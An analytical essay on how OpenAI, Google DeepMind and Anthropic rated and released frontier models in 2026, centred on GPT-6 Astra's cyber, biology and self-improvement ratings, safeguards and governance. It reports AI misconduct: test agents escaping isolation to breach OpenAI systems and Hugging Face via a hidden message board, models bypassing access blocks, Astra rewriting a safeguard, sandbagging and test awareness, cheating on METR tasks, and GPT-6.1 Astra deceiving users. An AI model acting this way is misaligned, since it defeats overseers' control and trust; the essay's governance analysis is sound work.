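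OpenAI reported Astra's results on the old tests a final time, so readers can check whether changing the tests just before a major release lowered the risk level. Astra scored 0 percent on the protein test, against a threshold of 30, and 11.27 percent on the DNA test, against a threshold of 90. It would have stayed below Critical under either set of tests.

### From a perfect score to a Critical rating in cybersecurity

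Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in a browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it gets full marks if any of five attempts succeeds completely. Astra scored 100 percent even on the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

OpenAI nevertheless gave the result little weight because of contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material, or something close to it, during training. The flaws and many discussions of them were already public. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different documented flaw and succeeded with that one, which took skill but also shows how much memory can help.

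OpenAI then built a similar benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, as it explained two days before the release. Astra's success rate on it was 31.5 percent. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines several attempts, while the newer figure counts only complete attacks. Astra also found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

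A comparison with GPT-6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, shows more clearly what the newer tests add.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra (Critical) | GPT-6 Sol (High) |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: known flaws | 100% | 81.7% |
| SEC-bench Pro: finding flaws in JavaScript software | 85.4% | 66.3% |
| Sandbox Bench: 22 targets, nearly all with previously unknown flaws | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| Internal version of ExploitBench: recent flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% |

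The two models look fairly close on ExploitBench, but Astra's success rate is roughly six to ten times as high on recent or unknown flaws. Because the Critical threshold concerns zero-days, Astra's lower scores on those flaws are better evidence for the rating than its perfect score on ExploitBench.

OpenAI's text gives no indicative threshold for any of its cybersecurity benchmarks. The decision depended heavily on the expert-supervised trials against a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra had access to the web and could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. Astra took 29 hours to break the first browser version and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system in less than 12 hours.

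Contamination cannot explain the successes in these trials, because Astra could not have memorised flaws that nobody had published. In AI-assisted hacking, a human partner usually picks the promising leads and steers the model away from dead ends, which makes the model's own ability hard to judge. The rules of these trials forbade such help. However, the trials had few targets. Two successes show that a model can do something, but not how often it would succeed elsewhere. An outside firm's successes against other products strengthened the case.

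OpenAI relied on the automated tests to conclude that neither Sol nor Luna had reached Critical. That is sensible where the scores are far apart, and expert trials are expensive. It also means a model must do well on the automated tests before it is given the harder expert trial.

### Why a score may be too low or too high

OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. In the browser trial, for example, a test that stopped after 24 hours would have recorded no working attack. After release, users can spend months looking for better prompts and building better tools, and OpenAI says it will reassess its tests as these methods improve.

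The refusal-adjusted score is an upper estimate only for that particular run. It is the most Astra could have scored if it had answered everything. The same model might score higher with better tools.

Contamination can instead raise a score, making a model look more capable than it is. For a safety decision, this is usually less dangerous than underestimating the model, since it may lead to safeguards the model does not need. But it can also hide real progress, because a later model has less room to improve its score.

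The same thing happens when a test becomes saturated, meaning that strong models score too close to the maximum for it to tell them apart. For this reason, OpenAI retired two cybersecurity tests that it had used for the High threshold. It also dropped a saturated programming test from its self-improvement suite, along with another test that contained impossible problems. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described a similar problem with its best-known measure. Most of the tasks behind it took people eight hours or less, which left little room to measure models that could do longer work.

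That measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Cheating can make it almost meaningless. R&D World reported that METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if it counted attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and more than 270 hours if it accepted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The choice of how to count cheating resembles OpenAI's decision about refusals, but has a far larger effect.

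A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In simulations of everyday coding work, OpenAI found signs that the model suspected a test in 9.6 percent of Astra's written reasoning, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This method cannot detect suspicions that a model doesn't write down. OpenAI also ran trials in which it told Astra to underperform on purpose, and found that it might not reliably catch a model doing so. The framework suggests finding a test that overcomes the problem, or else using a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

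Such an estimate is easy to make for refusals because OpenAI can count them. It is harder to make for deliberate underperformance because a deliberate wrong answer can look exactly like one caused by a lack of ability.

### The disputed rating for self-improvement

Astra's rating in AI self-improvement is the hardest of the three to check. OpenAI used five automated tests. The most informative of these contains 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent, or 32 of the 41.

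OpenAI says this is below its indicative threshold for High, but the text of the system card does not give the threshold. For the other four tests, which cover chip programming, training a small model, improving an existing model and data-science competitions, the text mentions no threshold. An appendix from 22 September describes Astra's result on the debugging test as below the Critical threshold. Both statements can be true, since a model below High is also below Critical, but they leave unclear which level the test is supposed to detect.

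The missing threshold matters a great deal because the test has so few bugs. If the threshold is 80 percent, one more solved bug would have put Astra above it. If it is 95 percent, Astra needed seven more. Chance could also have changed Astra's score by several bugs. Treating the 41 bugs as a random sample gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 63 to 88 percent for its underlying success rate.

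OpenAI points out that Astra still solves "only a subset" of the difficult problems, but that is true of any score below 100 percent. The 41 bugs are in the test because OpenAI's researchers eventually fixed them all. This doesn't show how many a single mid-career engineer would fix in a reasonable time, which is the comparison the High threshold seems to require.

The threshold depends on the model's "impact" on research, which OpenAI compares with that of a "highly performant" engineer assisting each researcher. A debugging score is only indirect evidence of that impact.

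Other statements from the company make the rating look low. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from fairly loose instructions. The Decoder quoted OpenAI researcher Kathy Shi as saying that a team of senior researchers might once have done this work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had also placed Sol below High.

On 6 September, three days after publishing Astra's rating, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, writing code faster and running more experiments. Many felt that these tools were "meaningfully accelerating research progress".

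The lower rating is defensible. An intern is junior to a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI said that people still set the priorities and judged which results were worth pursuing. It also warned that overall progress would probably lag behind measures such as the amount of code. Later figures give the lower rating some support. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to running trained models. A human engineer with that record would not count as highly performant.

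An AI assistant can have a large impact without being as reliable as a good engineer, because it can work overnight and a researcher can run many copies at once and discard the failures. Whether Astra belongs at High therefore depends on whether OpenAI compares the quality of one assistant with that of one engineer, or the total effect of having such assistants with that of hiring engineers. The word "impact" fits the second comparison better.

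*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives an outside view of the abilities involved. It tested public models up to that month, so it does not settle what Astra could do in September. The report found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with answers a computer can check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them.

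Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR had models design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here as well. METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

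Someone could cite the METR report for or against a High rating, because it found models as good as skilled people at some tasks but weak in judgement. Weak judgement is a better argument against Critical than against High. The High threshold refers to a research engineer assistant, who would spend much of the day writing code, speeding it up and debugging it. These are mostly the tasks on which METR found models as good as skilled people. Choosing a research direction or deciding what to measure is closer to the work of a research scientist, and OpenAI uses a superhuman research scientist as its early sign of Critical.

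A company could also try to measure the effect on research directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) did this at a rival company, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's central estimate: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate is imprecise and is not direct evidence about Astra, but unlike a test of 41 bugs, it addresses the question behind OpenAI's threshold.

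OpenAI's system card contains no such measurement for Astra. Given the threshold's wording and what OpenAI said three days later about its own research, a High rating would have been at least as defensible as the one it chose.

### Who chooses the pass mark

OpenAI selects the tests, sets the indicative thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. A company in this position could get a lower risk level without falsifying anything, by choosing a test that its model will fail or setting the threshold a little above the score it expects.

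OpenAI's framework defines indicative thresholds as scores that the company has determined in advance. Outsiders can confirm that only if they see the thresholds before the results. OpenAI first gave the pass marks for the three new Critical biology tests in the same document as Astra's scores, and the text gives no pass mark for the debugging test.

Two of Astra's three ratings support the usual reply that OpenAI chooses the higher risk level in doubtful cases. In biology, the company counted every refusal as a correct answer and chose High despite a failed test and a lack of conclusive laboratory studies. In cybersecurity, it discounted a perfect score but still chose Critical after collecting better evidence.

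The cybersecurity rating is the more convincing of the two because it led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. The High rating in biology was much less of a burden, since GPT-5.6 Sol already had that rating and OpenAI could build on existing safeguards.

OpenAI gave caution less weight when it rated self-improvement, and its motive is hard to guess. The only specific safeguard the framework requires for a High rating in this area is a security standard that Astra already had to meet because of its other ratings, so avoiding the rating would have spared OpenAI little extra work. But by rating Astra High, OpenAI would have been telling the public that AI self-improvement "may be beginning to accelerate". Astra would also have been only one level below Critical, where the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it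 has specified adequate safeguards.

The reply about caution therefore describes what OpenAI did in two cases, not a rule that anyone can hold the company to. On testing, the framework commits OpenAI only to taking uncertainty into account. Publishing the threshold for the debugging test would be an easy improvement, because OpenAI could keep the bugs themselves secret. Readers could then see whether Astra had missed a High score by one bug or by nine.

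## What safeguards must be shown before a release

A model rated High or Critical can still be released. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical for cybersecurity. Since 2025, the company has asked whether a model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, regardless of how capable the model is without them.

### The evidence OpenAI accepts

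OpenAI staff list the plausible ways a release could lead to a disaster, choose safeguards against each one, and decide how to measure every safeguard and what score it must reach. They put this in a Safeguards Report, along with an assessment of the residual risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

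OpenAI accepts different claims about safeguards depending on whether the harm would come from a person misusing the model or from the model doing something nobody authorised.

| Route to harm | What OpenAI may claim | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | People cannot get the dangerous help | How much effort expert attackers need to succeed; results of public competitions |
| Misuse | Monitoring stops misuse before the harm grows too large | Share of harmful activity detected; time taken to fix a known weakness |
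| Misuse | The people with access will not abuse it | Gradual release to wider groups, with a watch for abuse |
| Unauthorised action | The model cannot do such things alone | Tests of long-range autonomy |
| Unauthorised action | Its values, or its obedience to instructions, rule them out | Tests that try to provoke misconduct; the record of earlier models |
| Unauthorised action | People and other AI systems would catch it | Trials with a deliberately hostile agent |
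| Unauthorised action | It lacks the access it would need | Attacks on the barriers around it |

OpenAI must cover every plausible known path to severe harm with at least one of these claims, so good monitoring can make up for weak refusals. The company has dropped its earlier method of rerunning the capability tests with the model's safeguards switched on. Zach Stein-Perlman welcomed the change in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Safeguards usually work when someone simply asks a dangerous question, but a determined attacker will try other methods.

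The examples in the table are for models at High. For Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025, the company expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but Astra did so before the update. On 1 September, OpenAI said that the safeguards on such a model must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using it to attack hardened systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes by itself. This is the closest thing to a published Critical standard for cybersecurity, but it does not define "robustly" or "quickly".

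### Astra's safeguards

OpenAI planned for three kinds of cyber catastrophe: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial systems or other critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. It relies on several layers of protection against misuse.

Refusal training teaches Astra to decline requests that break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting for accounts that look risky, and Astra then also declines most requests that could help with either attack or defence.

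Monitoring covers harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model reviews them and blocks dangerous answers. In higher-risk uses, other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect a worrying pattern, the answer pauses while a separate system checks whether the answer is harmful.

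Account enforcement acts on users rather than single answers. Repeated attempts to get forbidden help can lead to automated or human review, and then to restrictions or a ban. This matters most in biology, where OpenAI expects a would-be attacker to need tailored help with many steps, so it worries less about any one bad answer. This reasoning applies less well to cybersecurity, because other people can copy a finished exploit. But Astra took 29 hours to build its first browser attack, which gives a monitor some time to notice.

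OpenAI also gives vetted defenders more help than the public gets, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Security staff often have to build a demonstration attack to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4 percent of such tasks under its standard safeguards and 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. For these users, protection against misuse therefore depends mainly on vetting, monitoring and account security. The percentages don't measure how often the vetting would admit the wrong person.

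The last layer protects the model itself. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra, limits who can access them, and isolates risky research from other networks. It describes these controls but gives no score for them.

### What the 91.5 percent leaves out

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI's 95 percent confidence intervals, 88.4 to 94.4 and 53.9 to 64.1, do not overlap, so chance does not explain the gap.

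The comparison still makes Astra look better than it should, because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier OpenAI models, so a low score for Sol was to be expected. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which is some evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. Astra scored lowest in cybersecurity, the only area where it is rated Critical, and refused between 94.7 and 98.3 percent of prompts in the four other categories, which cover biology and violence.

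The test also leaves out every safeguard except the model's own refusals, so 8.5 percent is a poor estimate of how many harmful requests would succeed in practice. If, hypothetically, the monitors stopped 90 percent of the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, only 0.85 percent would get through (8.5% × 10%). This assumes that requests that get past the refusal training are no more likely than others to get past the monitors. If the same requests get past both, the figure could be as high as 8.5 percent. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make such shared failures less likely, but it gives no figure for how often they still happen.

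Real attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 percent of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and repeated attempts may get an account banned. So the refusal rate means little unless we also know how quickly OpenAI acts against such accounts, and it gives no figure for this.

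Tests of the whole system show more directly whether its safeguards work. OpenAI tried previously reported jailbreaks against Astra with its safeguards on, and none produced a working exploit on ExploitBench, where the model scores 100 percent without safeguards. OpenAI's automated searches then found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against those. One part of this effort took the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single AI chip. OpenAI accepts that some jailbreaks will always exist and aims to make them hard to find, but it doesn't say how hard is enough.

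The score also depends on who writes the questions. The nonprofit SecureBio found that a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9 percent of the biology requests it should have refused, while the model alone scored 98.2 percent on OpenAI's own test of severe biology jailbreaks.

### When the model acts without permission

To guard against unauthorised action by a model, OpenAI relies first on alignment, meaning that the model has the goal of staying within its instructions or at least reliably stays within them. The second safeguard is monitoring.

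After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, made a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra never did. In another test, models encountered a warning or an access block while working. Sol looked for a way around it in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent.

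OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with each model. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one of its flagged runs, Astra rewrote a safeguard that was stopping it from deploying unreviewed code. The monitor flagged neither model at the highest severity level, which is reserved for actions that are part of a larger misaligned plan.

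By a standard rule, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. For zero cases in 54,218 tasks, that limit is about 1 in 18,000, which would still allow about 5,500 cases if people gave Astra 100 million similar tasks. The limit also assumes that the replayed tasks resemble real ones and that the monitor misses nothing. OpenAI warns that its internal work differs from outside use.

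In simulated security exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled that access out. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave better on a real network.

The monitoring system reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and it can pause or end a task. OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss misconduct or step in too late. The company also found that Astra's reasoning is less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, but released the model anyway because the alignment results had improved. But the monitor in the replayed tasks judged misconduct by reading the model's reasoning, so if that reasoning has become less informative, some of the evidence for better alignment is less reliable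 too. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment, but it has not disclosed the limit.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google requires one before it externally releases a model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. Such a model also needs a residual risk assessment, as do models at the lower Tracked Capability Levels.

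A simple safety case for a model with dangerous hacking skills might look like this (the example is invented):

- **Conclusion:** releasing the model adds only an acceptable amount of expected harm from cyberattacks.
- **Premise 1:** few attackers can get past the safeguards. The evidence is refusal rates and attempts to break them.
- **Premise 2:** those who do get past them gain little before the company stops them. The evidence is the speed and accuracy of monitoring.
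- **Premise 3:** nobody can steal the model and remove its safeguards. The evidence is security testing.

Laying out the argument this way helps readers see which premise matters most and what would follow if it were false. For Astra, OpenAI published mostly a list of safeguards and scores, which leaves readers to connect the two themselves.

Google also considers how widely it will release the model, how often people have tried to misuse similar models, and what else is available. If another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected, Google reasons that its own release adds less risk. OpenAI has a similar rule, but it may relax its safeguards in response to a rival only if it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release, publicly discloses the change, remains more protective than the rival, and judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Google's framework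 has no such conditions. Google's reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic covers its models in a single safety argument instead of writing a new one for each release. It describes a Risk Report as an assessment of the overall level of risk, including whether the benefits to the world justify it. The format grew out of a pilot by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), who concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible.

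The latest report, from August 2026, runs to 186 pages, according to the commentary *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), notes that it covers events only up to 15 July. It deals with misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Put together with Anthropic's policy and its earlier work on sabotage, the argument about misalignment goes roughly as follows:

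1. Powerful organisations, including Anthropic, use AI models heavily for important work. In its February report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic warned that a model with such access could manipulate decisions or plant security flaws, either in pursuit of dangerous goals or by mistake.
2. This leads to catastrophe only if the model is inclined to do it, is able to do it, and escapes notice until the damage is irreversible. A developer can therefore argue for safety from good behaviour, limited ability, restricted access or close monitoring.
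3. The evidence about behaviour has become worse. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.
4. Anthropic therefore raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".
5. The benefits of the current models still outweigh the risks, so the models pass what Anthropic calls a "societal cost-benefit test", according to a news report carried by Webull.

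The conclusion depends heavily on the last two steps. A few incidents changed the rating by one word, but it is unclear how many more would change it again. Under the risk-benefit test, a large enough benefit could justify almost any risk, and Anthropic is estimating the value of its own products. OpenAI's wording at least keeps the focus on risk alone.

The August report gives another reason for caution about its evidence. A training fault let the private reasoning of two of the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, influence their rewards in at least 2.7 percent of training episodes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reassuring reasoning, which would make that reasoning a worse guide to its intentions.

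The security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive cyber capability has no separate chapter or rating in Anthropic's report, yet drives more of the report's changes than anything else. One cause of those changes was a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access without its normal safeguards and saw sustained, potentially harmful activity. Anthropic thus considers whether its model might attack somebody on its own initiative, but does not separately rate the risk of a criminal using it to do so, a risk that made up half of OpenAI's case for Astra.

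An explicit argument gives critics specific reasoning to challenge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. If Anthropic had published just a rating, critics could have said only that it seemed too optimistic.

### How much is enough

None of the three companies gives a number for the residual risk it will accept. OpenAI wants risk "sufficiently" minimised, Google wants it at an "acceptable level", and Anthropic wants the benefits to outweigh it.

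Stein-Perlman criticised OpenAI in 2025 because its framework lists sensible kinds of safeguard but never says how sure the company must be that they work. The requirement that safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk only restates the goal, and it could be applied to any dangerous capability. One company could demand a refusal rate of 99 percent and another 60 percent, and both would satisfy it. Stein-Perlman concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". He was even more worried about misalignment, because good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about a model that might misbehave only rarely.

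The usual reply is that nobody has a credible way to calculate such a number. Google says its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. Anthropic's experience supports this. When it introduced Risk Reports in February 2026, it said they would "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but its headline ratings are still given in words.

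OpenAI could set a required level of assurance without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A made-up probability could do harm by making a guess look like a measurement. OpenAI could instead say how many hours of expert work a serious jailbreak should take, what share of harmful activity its monitors must catch, and how fast it must fix a known weakness. Its framework already lists measures of this kind and requires staff to set a threshold for each safeguard.

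OpenAI keeps the full Safeguards Report private, partly because some details would help attackers. That is a fair reason to withhold a description of how a monitor works, but a much weaker reason to withhold the refusal rate Astra had to reach, since OpenAI has already published its actual rate of 91.5 percent.

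## Who makes the release decision, and three decisions examined

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the Safeguards Report but cannot approve or block a release. According to an appendix to OpenAI's framework, the group makes a recommendation to leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive has chosen. Leadership makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. Leadership can also decide without hearing from the group, so the group cannot "filibuster".

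Leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. A member who often recommended against launches could lose the seat within a year. Employees provide a modest check because any of them can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. Leadership therefore could not easily ignore the group in secret.

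The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course, so directors can stop a release. But the framework does not require their approval beforehand, so they would have to notice the problem and step in. Overruling a chief executive can also be hard in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though not over a particular release, and he was back within five days.

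At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide together what to develop or release. They both review and approve each Risk Report, and jointly decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic does not explain in its policy what happens if they disagree.

The two executives then share their decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who choose some of its directors. Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the Trust only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

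That exception makes sense, since almost any company can point to a less careful rival. But claiming that a model's benefits outweigh its risks leaves the executives at least as much discretion, and it does not trigger the same requirement. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers, but neither power lets the Trust stop a release.

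Google DeepMind leaves the decision to an internal governance body, which must accept the safety case before a model at a Critical Capability Level is generally released. The February 2025 version of its framework named three councils that might review the safety case, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google. The framework is less specific than the other two frameworks about who settles a disagreement.

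Under all three frameworks, the power to stop a release stays within the company, and no regulator, auditor or outside tester has a veto. OpenAI's board has the clearest power to overrule management, while Anthropic's board and Trust can veto a release in one situation.

### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and later added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

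In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams each take charge of one subject. The accounts differ on whether a preparedness team organised this way still exists. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued its denial.

Constantin objects that no single team now looks at all the risks together. One executive cannot do all the work of a team that compares evidence across subjects, even though OpenAI could answer that Jain oversees them all. The subjects in the company's statement are exactly the framework's three tracked categories. The statement names nobody for long-range autonomy or for models that undermine safeguards, which are closer to what had gone wrong in July.

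The reorganisation did not change who decides on a release, because the framework never gave the preparedness team that power. The reorganisation could still affect the decision, since the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive depend on the quality of the reports staff write for them.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It had made them less likely to refuse harmful requests so that the test would show what they could do. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, then into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that nobody had told them to attack the company.

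Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it before OpenAI had traced the cause. OpenAI confirmed the following week that its models were responsible. It promised to take its review of the incident to the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee.

The agents had been cooperating for months through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". METR later investigated the agents' behaviour.

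OpenAI has since tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and believes they would have prevented the break-in. But the damage happened during an internal test, where OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards, and a release decision cannot prevent harm a model does before anyone considers releasing it.

In response, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon allowed code to run again in a more limited way, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release.

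eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that this pause was narrower than the word implies. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and testing. Even so, Fortune reported that it was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety.

The company also changed who can stop work in progress. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that alerts the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. For a release, by contrast, leadership can go ahead even if the Safety Advisory Group says it lacks confidence in the safeguards.

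### GPT-6 Astra: a rating that changed the terms of release

Astra reached the top of OpenAI's cybersecurity scale while the company was still dealing with the consequences of the break-in, which did not involve Astra.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| July to August | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the break-in, including some training for Astra |
| 7 August | Announces that it cannot rule out Critical ability, and pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security rules |
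| 18 August | Keeps its largest planned training run on hold, along with many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarts the large training run |
| 1 September | Rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Releases Astra, with advanced cybersecurity functions restricted |

The rating probably did not cause all of these delays. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the break-in, and some pause would probably have happened even if Astra had been less capable at hacking. The large run that restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back did not directly delay the model that came out in September.

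OpenAI took other measures because of the rating, or because it suspected Astra would reach it. It reached its conclusion the night before the 7 August announcement, then applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra and paused whatever did not yet comply. It also began to monitor every use of the model with tools, which it had previously required only for training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

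These steps stopped short of the halt in development that the framework prescribes for a Critical model. In August, OpenAI slowed development but allowed Astra work that met the new rules to continue. It could do this because it had not yet rated the model Critical, although it could not rule that rating out. By the time it made the rating official, it had also decided that the safeguards were adequate, so the framework no longer required a halt.

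OpenAI acted on the suspicion without waiting for proof, as a cautious company should. Under the framework, it should also start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. But a company that delays the formal rating until its safeguards are ready never has to stop, which could be seen as a loophole. A clearer rule would specify what must stop while a rating is in doubt.

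OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first saying that it might be Critical. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that time was a delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. The US government did not impose the wait. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

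The rating had a more visible effect on what customers received. OpenAI first gave the advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to vetted defenders next. It warned everyone else that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that the limits would hinder some agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses.

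In this case, the rating helped determine how OpenAI developed the model and which functions most people could use. There is much less evidence that it put the release in doubt. OpenAI treated the Critical rating as a list of work to finish before launch, and finished that work in less than four weeks.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: stopped by a different standard

On 28 September, 25 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had been aiming for an October launch. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

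Jain told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it also went beyond its instructions more often, continuing without asking for permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

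This bar was separate from the framework's capability thresholds, since Jain's complaints were about how the model tended to behave rather than what it could do. A model can lie about a simple coding task without being good at hacking or biology. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra had been Critical for cybersecurity, that alone would not have ruled out a release, as OpenAI had just shown with Astra.

OpenAI had introduced separate standards for alignment over the summer. In August, it began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, as part of an approach it said "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". At Astra's launch, OpenAI described a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before staff can use it internally. The company has not published the score GPT-6.1 Astra needed or how far short the model fell.

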